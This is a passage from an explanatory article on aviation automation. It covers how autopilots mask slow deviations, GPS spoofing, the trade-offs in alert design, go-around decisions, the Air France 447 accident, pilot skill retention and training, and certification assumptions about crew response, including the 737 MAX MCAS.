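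The thrust lever asymmetry grew for 83 seconds, and by the end the two levers beside the pilots were 37 degrees apart. The investigators said the pilots "had sufficient time to monitor the thrust lever asymmetry," which is fair if judged by elapsed time alone. But until the bank warning, the crew had to find the fault without an alert, and for much of that time the aircraft appeared to be making the turn they had asked for.

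The autothrottle had a monitor that compared engine thrust with the position of the spoilers, which the autopilot raises to help hold a wing down. The monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle when this comparison showed that the autopilot was countering uneven thrust. FlightGlobal reports that investigators believed a wrong spoiler reading prevented this. The autothrottle did not disconnect until five seconds after the autopilot did.

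Pilots had reported autothrottle problems on the aircraft 65 times in eight years, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *'Prolonged and Unresolved' Problem*. Engineers often cleaned electrical connectors and returned the aircraft to service when tests found nothing wrong. The aircraft's recorder also showed seven episodes of uneven thrust that no pilot had entered in the technical log. In one of them, in March 2020, the aircraft rolled 41 degrees to the left with the same captain in command. As with the false radio heights at Amsterdam, crews who recovered left little record of how close they had come to an accident.

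Crews can also recover from a masked disturbance. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2024) describes a Boeing 737 climbing out of Brisbane in 2023 whose captain meant to unlock the cockpit door but operated the rudder trim switch instead. The crew noticed a brief movement but saw nothing abnormal. About five seconds later, the aircraft began to roll left. The first officer tried unsuccessfully to correct the roll through the autopilot, then levelled the wings by hand. At the same time, the captain released the switch, which removed the disturbance.

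### False satellite positions

An autopilot can also hide a deviation by following false information accurately. Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft. A transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a wrong position or time (spoofing). Crews usually notice jamming because the receiver loses its position and the equipment reports the loss. After spoofing, the equipment may still show the position as valid.

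If a false signal gradually shifts the calculated position to the right, the autopilot steers left to bring it back to the route. The map shows the aircraft on course while its true path moves left. At a drift of 2 metres a second, the aircraft would be about one nautical mile off course after 15 minutes. The flight management system can compare the satellite position with ground beacons and with the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movements. But an inertial position can drift by up to about two nautical miles an hour, so a false signal that shifted the position more slowly than that would be hard to distinguish from normal error.

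Many of the false signals that airliners have received were much cruder, moving the calculated position by tens of miles at once, often to an airport. A crew can spot such a jump on the map, but the false position may still contaminate the inertial system's corrections and affect navigation after the aircraft has left the area.

Terrain warnings also depend on an accurate position, because the equipment compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. A false position can trigger a "pull up" warning at cruising altitude or suppress a warning near a mountain. Crews who get repeated false warnings may switch the function off or stop believing it. False GPS altitudes can also make unreliable the altimeter-setting monitor that would have warned the Paris crew in 2022.

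Interference with satellite navigation has become common in some regions. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Countries around the Baltic Sea told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In June 2025, EASA and the airline association IATA cited a 220 percent rise in losses of GPS signal between 2021 and 2024. These figures come from different regions and counting methods, and include a great deal of jamming. They show that crews often lose an independent check on their position, but they don't measure how often an aircraft drifts off course unnoticed.

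### Earlier alerts and their cost

The simplest remedy is to show pilots where a quantity is heading. Many airliners have a speed trend arrow, which points to the speed the aircraft will reach in ten seconds at its current rate of change. When the speed is falling by 1 knot a second, the arrow is 10 knots long and fairly conspicuous. At 0.2 knots a second it is only 2 knots long, so it is least noticeable in a slow deviation. The arrow also helps only if a pilot looks at it, and it would not have shown how much control the autopilot had left.

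An alert does not depend on where pilots are looking, but setting it to trigger earlier produces more false alarms. Suppose speed normally varies around its target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 knots. It would be at least 15 knots low about 0.009 percent of the time and at least 10 knots low about 0.6 percent, roughly 70 times as often. In the earlier example, moving the alert from 15 knots low to 10 would give the pilot five more seconds. Designers can suppress many false alarms by requiring the condition to last for a set time, but a three-second requirement, for example, would leave only two of those five seconds.

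Rare dangers make this trade-off harder. If a dangerous drift occurs on one flight in a million and a false alarm sounds on one flight in 10,000, pilots will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one, even if the alert catches every real drift. They would have good reason to check an alert before acting on it, which takes time.

The FAA encountered this problem in 1999, when it proposed a policy on autopilot alerts. The draft called for an alert before a developing condition led to an automatic disconnection, an unsafe attitude or a stall warning. Manufacturers and others replied that some of the proposed thresholds fell within normal flight and would cause frequent nuisance alarms. They also said that some faults require the autopilot to disconnect immediately. The final policy narrowed the aim to alerting pilots before a situation that could need exceptional skill, and it exempted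 sudden failures. It kept the alert for conditions that build up, such as an autopilot that has been near its roll limit for some time.

One commenter also argued that such alerts would make pilots less likely to monitor the aircraft. The agency disagreed, saying the alerts would supplement pilots' vigilance. The laboratory work on complacency provides some support for the objection. But pilots can see only indirectly how much control the autopilot has left, so an alert would replace little of the monitoring they do now.

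The bank-angle alert that the NTSB proposed after the Comair accident avoids much of the false-alarm problem. It would sound when the aircraft exceeded the steepest bank the autopilot was allowed to command, which should rarely happen in normal automatic flight. Comair's aircraft passed 30 degrees eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected, so the alert would have come at least 13 seconds before the warning the crew heard. It would have helped less at Jakarta, where the bank grew from 24 to 37 degrees in six seconds, so an alert at 30 degrees would have sounded only about three seconds before the existing one. Comparing the bank with the selected heading could have revealed sooner that the aircraft was turning the wrong way.

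A low-speed alert with a fixed threshold would not have helped Comair's crew. The FAA suggested considering an alert at speeds below about 1.2 times the stall speed, which is 137 knots for a published stall speed of 114, but the aircraft went out of control at 146 knots. Ice makes a wing stall at a higher speed and a smaller angle of attack, so the alert threshold has to change as well. On the ATR 42 and 72, propeller aircraft that have also had icing accidents, switching on the anti-icing system lowers the angle that triggers the stall warning from 12.5 to 7.5 degrees. This warns the crew earlier in ice without adding false alarms in clear air, provided they have recognised the icing.

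An autopilot effort warning would address masking most directly, because it would respond to how much control the autopilot is applying rather than to the aircraft's attitude. It would have been most useful on the China Airlines flight, where the autopilot countered the lost thrust for minutes. On the Comair flight, an alert at 10 degrees of wheel movement would have given the crew about eight seconds. But turbulence and ordinary turns also require large corrections, so the warning would need to compare the effort with what the manoeuvre normally requires, or sound only if the effort persists.

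Crews can also remove the masking by flying manually. After the Comair accident, the investigators recommended that pilots of propeller airliners disconnect the autopilot whenever they turn on the anti-icing systems. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) noted that the investigators had often repeated this advice but had never put it on their list of most-wanted safety improvements. Manual flight restores the feel of the controls, but it adds work when the crew is already busy with an approach in bad weather and may overlook something else.

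Even a well-timed alert comes while the pilots' hands are off the controls, so the FAA wanted alerts to come early enough, whenever possible, for pilots to take hold of the wheel and correct the thrust or trim. The FAA also warned in its policy that automatic disconnection may not be the safest response when the aircraft is badly out of balance. An autopilot that alerts the crew and keeps correcting lets them take the load gradually, with their hands already on the wheel.

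## Deciding to intervene and taking over

A crew that notices a deviation still has to decide how to respond. They may wait for the automation to correct it, give the automation a new target, take control themselves or, near the ground, abandon the landing. Airlines make some of these decisions in advance to save time. Their procedures set limits for speed, descent rate and position, and the pilot monitoring calls "speed" or "sink rate" when the aircraft exceeds one. At certain heights, called gates, pilots also have to check whether the approach is stable. If it is not, most airlines require a go-around.

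An aircraft flying at 140 knots on a 3-degree path descends 12.4 feet a second, so each height corresponds to a time before it reaches the runway:

time left = height ÷ 12.4

The table uses gates that Blajev and Curtis proposed in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation.

| Height | Time left | What the crew checks |
|---|---|---|
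| 1,000 feet | 81 seconds | Landing gear and flaps are in position |
| 500 feet | 40 seconds | Path, speed and thrust are all steady |
| 300 feet | 24 seconds | The approach is still stable. If not, the crew goes around at once |

At 200 feet, the usual decision height for a basic ILS approach, 16 seconds remain. Under this proposal, an approach is stable if the aircraft is close to the correct path, no more than 10 knots above the reference landing speed, and descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute with suitable thrust. The Foundation's older guidance requires a stable approach earlier, by 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather.

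The Amsterdam accident showed that a gate can save a crew from having to diagnose a problem, but only if someone speaks up. If pilots call out only when something is wrong, silence can mean that all is well, that the pilot monitoring has missed the deviation, or that a junior pilot does not want to challenge the captain. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend a call at every gate on every approach, with "unstable" repeated every 100 feet, or about every eight seconds, until the crew corrects the problem or goes around. They also advise the other pilot to answer "continue" instead of "landing", because "landing" can make a later go-around seem like a change of plan.

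### Why most crews continue

Crews rarely follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. According to Blajev and Curtis, between 3.5 and 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and 95 to 97 percent of those crews land anyway. These rates depend on how an unstable approach is defined. Most airline policies require a go-around when the aircraft exceeds a single limit, but some monitoring programmes count an approach as unstable only if it exceeds several. Low compliance is not inevitable, since a couple of airlines said their crews went around nearly every time they should.

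The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. Each pilot described either a recent unstable approach that ended in a landing or a recent go-around. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to describe one or the other. On average, these pilots rated the approaches they continued 2.4 and those they abandoned 4.2 on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed.

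Pilots who described a go-around were also more likely to remember someone prompting the crew to go around (56 percent, compared with 13 percent of those who described a landing). Fewer than half of the pilots who had continued the approach expected their company to reprimand them. Many also considered the rules unrealistic. They thought the aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and descent rate down to about 500 feet.

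Blajev and Curtis explain the low compliance as "normalization of deviance", in which people break a rule so often without consequences that breaking it becomes normal. Pilots said most of the landings they described had been uneventful. Managers seldom corrected the habit, and those who claimed to know their airline's compliance rate tended to overstate it by more than 50 percent.

The survey does not show how far the pilots misjudged the risk. Random assignment made the two groups of pilots comparable, but the approaches they described still differed. The go-arounds involved wind shear more often than the landings did (20 percent against 13 percent), and also poor visibility (19 percent against 10 percent), so some of those approaches probably seemed riskier because they were. The pilots were also recalling events from about three years earlier, on average, and knew how each had ended.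 Still, many who had landed said that they should have gone around, which is hard to explain if they had correctly judged the risk to be low.

Estimates of what better compliance would achieve are also uncertain. Blajev and Curtis say that go-arounds could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, a figure they get by multiplying 83 percent, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented, by 65 percent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing. But runway excursions make up only about a third of accidents, so preventing 83 percent of them would prevent about 27 percent of all accidents. The 54 percent estimate holds only if go-arounds would prevent the same share of other approach and landing accidents. Just over half of the landing excursions also followed a stable approach, so a check at 500 feet would not have caught them. Crews can still go around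 until they select reverse thrust, and the report recommends that they keep checking until then.

### The risks of going around

A go-around has risks of its own, partly because pilots seldom fly one. Blajev and Curtis report that a short-haul pilot may do so once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on one approach in 340. They began 40 percent of these go-arounds below 500 feet and 7 percent below 50 feet, where a normal descent leaves about four seconds before touchdown. About one go-around report in ten records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit.

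The investigators also reviewed 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports and judged 43 of them risky. In about four-fifths of the risky cases, the main problem was how the pilots handled the manoeuvre, and failure to start it properly was twice as common as a later mistake. The crew had delayed the decision in 39 percent of the high-risk cases but only 8 percent of the moderate-risk ones. The cases were not a random sample, so the percentages do not apply to go-arounds in general, but they suggest that a crew that hesitates may face a harder manoeuvre and have less time for it.

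Surprise also seems to matter. High-risk go-arounds were more likely than moderate-risk ones to surprise the crew and to begin below the decision altitude. *ALG JSAIT Final Report*, by a US government and industry safety team, similarly found that crews typically exceeded more limits when they began a go-around somewhere other than the published missed approach point, where the procedure is designed to begin. Training that always starts a go-around at the decision altitude leaves out many of the harder cases.

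The 300-foot gate is meant to avoid unnecessary go-arounds while leaving enough height for the necessary ones. Blajev and Curtis test it against an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, with its engines at idle. If the engines take eight seconds to produce enough thrust and the descent continues unchanged until then:

height left for the crew to react = 300 − (25 × 8) = 100 feet

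At that rate, the aircraft descends 100 feet in four seconds. The calculation is pessimistic, because raising the nose slows the descent before the engines reach full thrust. Another estimate in the report puts the height loss at about 100 feet, which would leave the crew eight seconds. Neither estimate allows much time for discussion, so a lower gate would be safe only if pilots treated it as a command.

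The Foundation's reviewers wanted airlines to try the new gates before it formally adopted them. Pilots may be more likely to follow a rule they consider reasonable, but the new gates also allow an unstable aircraft closer to the ground. Nobody had established the height at which continuing becomes riskier than going around, and Blajev and Curtis listed that as further work.

### Taking control

In a go-around, the crew follows a set procedure, but many other takeovers begin without a plan. The pilot flying announces that he or she has control, takes hold of the controls and disconnects the autopilot. If the autothrottle may be part of the problem, the pilot disconnects it too, because it can undo a correction, as it did at Amsterdam.

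The pilot then sets a suitable pitch (nose angle) and thrust. At a given weight, altitude and flap setting, each combination of pitch and thrust produces a predictable speed and rate of climb. A pilot who knows a few of these combinations can keep the aircraft flying safely even without a reliable airspeed reading. The pilot monitoring checks the result and calls out any deviation.

Diagnosis comes after the pilots have control of the flight path. They can set pitch and thrust in a few seconds, but may need minutes to identify a failed sensor from several alerts and conflicting displays. If both pilots start working on the fault immediately, neither may notice that the aircraft is leaving its path.

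### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can work out the airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to "alternate law", in which they no longer prevented a stall.

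| Time after autopilot disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft begins to roll right. The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot flying adds full thrust and pulls the nose up again |
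| about 1 minute | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft is close to its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The stall warning stops as the measured speeds become invalid |
| about 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 12 seconds | The first ground proximity warning sounds |
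| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

Everyone on board died. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying almost level at a normal speed, with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. Keeping the nose and thrust roughly where they were would have given the crew time to work out which instruments had failed. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The dangerous deviation began when the pilot flying pulled the nose up to about 11 degrees.

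The climb used up the aircraft's speed. Ignoring thrust and drag:

speed after climb = √(*v*² − 2 × *g* × *h*)

Here *v* is the speed before the climb, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height gained. An aircraft moving at about 470 knots through the air loses roughly 80 knots in a 3,000-foot climb. Drag reduced the speed further, and the thinner air gave the wings less lift at any given speed.

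French investigators concluded that the crew could have returned the aircraft to normal flight by lowering the nose even nine seconds after the continuous stall warning began. Further nose-up inputs then made recovery "uncertain, even impossible". The crew therefore probably had about a minute to intervene, although the aircraft took more than four minutes to reach the sea. By the time the captain returned, it was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the air was meeting its wings at more than 40 degrees.

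The information in the cockpit did little to help the pilots diagnose the problem. No message told them that the airspeed was unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed, which may have led them to fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and could have masked other sounds. The flight director disappeared and then returned with an instruction to raise the nose. Later, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the computers rejected the angle measurements when the indicated speed was very low. Lowering the nose made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning, so the correct action appeared to make things worse.

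The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. But he gave no target for pitch or altitude, and after the nose came down a little he went back to the fault messages and called the captain. At night and in cloud, he could not easily see how his colleague was moving the sidestick, a small control beside the seat. Both pilots said aloud that there was a speed problem, but neither called for the procedure for it.

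The investigators found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for that failure either. They also found that nearly all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Those flights survived, which suggests that in the first minute, leaving the flight path mostly alone matters more than diagnosing the problem correctly.

### Startle and surprise

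The investigators blamed the first abrupt control inputs partly on startle, but found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. It helps to separate startle from surprise, as Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher who studies how pilots respond to unexpected events, and her colleagues did in a model published in 2017. In their model, startle is a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the response to finding that events do not fit one's understanding of the situation. The two can occur separately, since a person can be startled by an alarm they expected or surprised by a quiet instrument reading.

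Startle usually fades within seconds, while surprise can last until the person finds a better explanation. Landman and colleagues call that explanation a frame, and it guides where pilots look and how they interpret warnings. Stress makes it harder to replace a frame that no longer fits, and a pilot without a usable one may fixate on a single cue or react to each alert separately. On this account, startle could explain the first pull on the Air France sidestick, and a wrong or missing frame could explain the minutes that followed. This fits the recording, but nobody can establish what the pilot believed.

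In a simulator experiment, also published in 2017, Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from an expected stall and a surprise one. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps when surprised, although they had just practised them. A good result in an announced exercise may therefore overstate how well a pilot would do on an ordinary flight.

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams similarly found that 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when abnormal events appeared in the form they knew from training. Their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same kinds of event appeared unexpectedly. Airlines often repeat a small set of exercises, so pilots may partly learn to recognise the exercise instead of the problem.

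### What pilots retain

The difficulty may also come from a lack of practice. The Air France pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for three minutes during each, he would have had 102 minutes of practice, less than half a percent of his flying time. All of it would have been at low altitude, where an aircraft responds to its controls differently than in the thin air at 35,000 feet.

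Pilots lose some skills faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They retained most of their ability to read the instruments and move the controls, but were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and go-arounds in a full simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group's basic control of the aircraft was mostly sound. On the approaches they flew by hand, with and without the flight director, the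 pilots strayed more than 10 knots from only three of 96 assigned speeds and never strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

Go-arounds were harder. The pilots who flew go-arounds by hand missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds, and the researchers thought this busy phase was more likely to overwhelm pilots' instrument scanning and control. On arrivals, pilots missed 8 percent of assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 23 percent when they followed the flight director by hand. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers suspected problems with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when it is used without the autopilot.

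The pilots had more trouble navigating without the FMS. Seven of the 16 missed the starting point for the go-around by at least two nautical miles, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. The pilots could operate the older radio equipment, but often failed to check the chart, work out where they were and prepare the next step. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date is "flat-out intellectual work".

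The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly switching off the alerts that would have identified them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | What happened | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from the assigned altitude | 81% |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from the assigned heading | 56% |
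| Wrong airspeed on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, so the delays came mainly from working out what it was and responding to it. When the airspeed reading was false, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning four to 13 times. The pilots had less help than on a real flight, because the other pilot was working with the researchers and did not point out errors or suggest solutions.

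The correlation between mind wandering and navigation errors was 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots might keep their thinking skills by actively following the flight while the automation flies it. With only 16 pilots, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not determine how much skill the pilots had lost or whether automation was the cause. All of the pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments, and pilots who never mastered those skills might do worse.

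### More hand flying or more surprises

Most people in the industry agree that pilots need more practice, but they emphasise different kinds. Many pilots and manufacturers want more hand flying. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a safety forum where Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, said that pilots who regularly fly without automation know what pitch attitudes to expect and how the aircraft behaves. If the automation then disconnects, the situation is familiar. Another participant complained that airlines require automation for most of the flight but expect pilots to handle its failures manually.

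Some research supports this view. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) cites a study by Young, Fanjoy and Suckow of 110 professional pilots, in which instructors rated those who used automation lower on manual flying and on checking one instrument against another. This does not prove that automation caused the difference, because the pilots may have differed in other ways. Casner and colleagues found only a degree of "rustiness" in manual control and recommended some extra practice. They also doubted that following a flight director by hand helps a pilot's instrument scan much, because the director shows the pilot which way to steer.

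At the same forum, David Woods, whose work with Nadine Sarter helped define automation surprise, argued for practising non-routine situations. Rosenkrans quotes him as saying, "You have to practice handling a cascade of events." In a cascade, one fault causes others. For example, a blocked probe can produce false speeds, disconnect the autopilot, change the flight controls and trigger a series of alerts within seconds. Woods said researchers had recommended such practice since the mid-1990s, but the industry had not taken it seriously. He worried that automation works so well that pilots see only simple, smooth operation until several connected parts fail together.

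The best direct evidence for this approach comes from a 2018 experiment by Landman and colleagues. Two groups of pilots practised handling control problems in a simulator, one with varied problems in an unpredictable order and the other in a predictable way. The first group did better in a later test with an unfamiliar, surprising problem. The experiment was small, and it tested the pilots soon after training, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts until an emergency years later.

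Practising "unexpected" events does not necessarily prepare pilots for real ones. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument indications in airline training handled the three faults no better than those who did not. The researchers suggested that the training might cover only a few familiar failures. The Air France crew had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise within the previous 15 months, but it did not include the many fault messages they saw over the Atlantic.

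Practising manual flying mainly shortens the time pilots need to act, while varied, unexpected exercises should shorten the time they need to diagnose and decide. The Air France pilots needed both kinds of practice, because gentle handling at high altitude would have given them enough time to diagnose the fault. Current evidence supports adding varied failures to training more strongly than adding many more hours of routine hand flying, because basic control skills seem to last better than diagnostic skills. It gives little guidance on how much of either pilots need. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, from Delft University of Technology, says that regulators need more research before they can base manual training standards on science.

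Airlines can have pilots hand-fly a simulator through an unfamiliar failure. On passenger flights, they can allow hand flying in good weather and light traffic, when the pilot monitoring has attention to spare. Pilots can also practise the mental part of flying with the autopilot on, for example by estimating when to begin the descent before looking at the flight management system's calculation.

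### What regulators and airlines require

US training rules now cover much of what went wrong on the Air France flight. Since March 2019, airline pilots have had to practise full stalls, upsets, slow flight and unreliable airspeed by hand in a simulator. The training also includes hand-flown departures and arrivals, and pilots must repeat most of it every 24 months. European rules require airlines to train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets. They also let airlines base recurrent training on varied scenarios and the skills pilots need, instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. This approach is closer to what Woods recommended.

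Regulators largely let airlines set their own policies on hand flying during passenger flights. In 2013, the FAA urged US airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions were suitable. In 2016, the US transportation department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA's nonmandatory 2022 guidance treats manual flying, use of the automation and monitoring as parts of a single task called flight path management. It advises airlines to write policies and training for all three.

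Airline policies therefore differ, even for the same aircraft. Rosenkrans describes two airlines with A330s that restricted "open descent", a mode that normally keeps the engines at idle. One prohibited it below 1,000 feet and the other below 500. On a normal approach path, the aircraft takes about 40 seconds to descend from 1,000 to 500 feet. Policies also leave pilots to judge when to stop using the automation. At a business aviation safety meeting in October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini said that pilots must know when automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*.

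The interval between simulator sessions may matter as much as their content. Mengelkoch and colleagues found a marked loss of procedural skill after four months, while the US rule allows up to 24 months between sessions of stall and unreliable-airspeed training. Airline pilots keep flying during that time, but they rarely use those skills. Casner and colleagues suggest that simpler computer-based simulators could help pilots practise navigation and fault diagnosis without a full-motion cockpit.

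## Judging whether pilots have enough time

Training can shorten the time a crew needs to respond, but the aircraft's design largely determines how much time the crew has. Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must show the regulator that dangerous failures are either very unlikely or manageable. Manufacturers classify many failures as manageable on the assumption that a pilot will step in.

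Engineers first name a failure, such as an autopilot that lowers the nose without a command. They classify its severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, according to its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. To do this, they must assume how the crew will respond. They then test that assumption with pilots in a simulator or in flight.

A failure's severity class determines how reliable the equipment must be. On the usual scale, a major failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A single fault may cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one. The same fault can fall into different classes depending on how the crew responds. An unwanted nose-down movement adds to the crew's workload if they stop it in three seconds, but the aircraft crashes if nobody does. An optimistic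 assumption about the crew's response therefore lowers the standard for the sensors, alerts and training that engineers specify afterwards.

### Where the clock starts

Under the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965), testers were to wait three seconds before correcting an autopilot fault in climb, cruise and descent, and one second in manoeuvres and on approach. The aircraft then had to recover without exceeding limits on speed and structural load. Testers measured the height it lost, and the manufacturer published the figure in the flight manual.

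Earlier test programmes had counted the three seconds from the moment an accelerometer showed the aircraft responding to the fault. Airline pilots have no such instrument to alert them, so under the 1965 guidance the count started when the pilot recognised the fault. The pilot might recognise it from a change in the flight path, an abnormal control movement or a reliable warning. The new method was stricter, because the aircraft deviated for longer before anyone corrected it. But the FAA justified the delays by past practice and by the rule that one pilot must always monitor the autopilot, and cited no measurements of pilots.

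The full time before a correction has two parts:

time before correction = time undetected + delay after recognition

The guidance set only the delay. In a flight test, a fault goes undetected for some time, because the pilot cannot recognise it until it has had some effect, and testers were not to tell the pilot when it would come. However, the pilot could know the purpose of the flight and would be waiting for something to go wrong.

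The Amsterdam crew reacted to the stick shaker as fast as the guidance assumes pilots will on an approach, but by then they had failed to notice for about a minute and a half that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode.

The FAA's current circular, AC 25.1329-1C, keeps the delays of three seconds in cruise and one second on approach, and gives more detail about recognition. For a sudden fault (a "hardover"), testers should normally allow at least one second for the pilot to recognise it. The pilot may recognise it from the aircraft's motion, a steep bank or an alert, but not from movement of the control column or wheel alone. The total time before a correction is therefore normally at least two seconds on approach and four in cruise.

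A slow fault, or slowover, has no minimum recognition time. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on what the pilot would notice.

| Phase of flight | What the pilot may notice in a slow fault | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | An altitude alert. A sideways drift may go unnoticed for a long time unless it triggers a bank alert | 3 seconds |
| Climb or descent | A change in vertical speed, pitch, bank or heading | 3 seconds |
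| Approach with vertical guidance | An agreed deviation from the path, such as one dot on the ILS scale in changing wind | 1 second |
| Last 80 feet or so before landing | The agreed deviation | None |

On an ILS approach, one dot of glide path deviation is usually about 0.36 degrees, or 60 feet when the aircraft is 500 feet up. Suppose a fault begins at that height and pushes the aircraft below its path at 5 feet a second. Because the beam narrows towards the runway, the deviation reaches one dot after about nine seconds. If the pilot is assumed to recognise the fault at that point and correct it after the standard one-second delay, nine of the ten seconds pass before recognition. The result therefore depends much more on the agreed recognition threshold than on the delay.

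An autopilot can hide some faults, so the FAA's circular advises manufacturers to consider an alert for uneven thrust, the problem on the Sriwijaya Air flight. It also calls for tests of the autopilot in icing, including tests of how the aircraft responds when the autopilot disconnects.

### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the pilots' actions with what Boeing had assumed during certification.

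The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when an angle-of-attack sensor read high enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

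Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not, including if it moved the stabilizer as far as the design allowed. It classified this failure as major in normal flight. In March 2016 it decided to revise MCAS to improve handling near a stall at lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the change in a simulator, and Boeing kept the classification.

That classification depended on several assumptions about the crew:

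- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim the aircraft, or change its configuration or flight conditions, to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls on all its models, and the FAA's guidance supported them. The agency wrote in its flight-test guide, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce such control forces.

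In the simulator, testers moved the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column getting heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a cause such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

On the 737 MAX, a false high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor also set off the stick shaker and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment it reviewed included these effects. The test pilots therefore had one problem with fairly clear cues, while an airline crew would also have a stall warning and conflicting instruments. The stall warning would mislead the crew, because it suggests that the nose is too high.

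### How three crews responded

Three crews encountered this failure, including one that had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight and landed safely.

| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air accident | Ethiopian Airlines accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
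| First response | Countered it with the trim switches | Countered it with the trim switches | Partly countered it, starting about 3 seconds after it ended |
| Later response | Switched off electric trim after several more movements | Kept countering the movements, but not fully at the end | Fully countered the second movement, then switched off electric trim with the aircraft still out of trim |
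| Outcome | Continued with manual trim and landed | Crashed | Crashed after electric trim came back on |

How quick the Ethiopian captain's response appears depends on the starting point. He began trimming about three seconds after the stabiliser stopped moving, but about 12 seconds after it started. By then, MCAS had already completed its first nose-down command.

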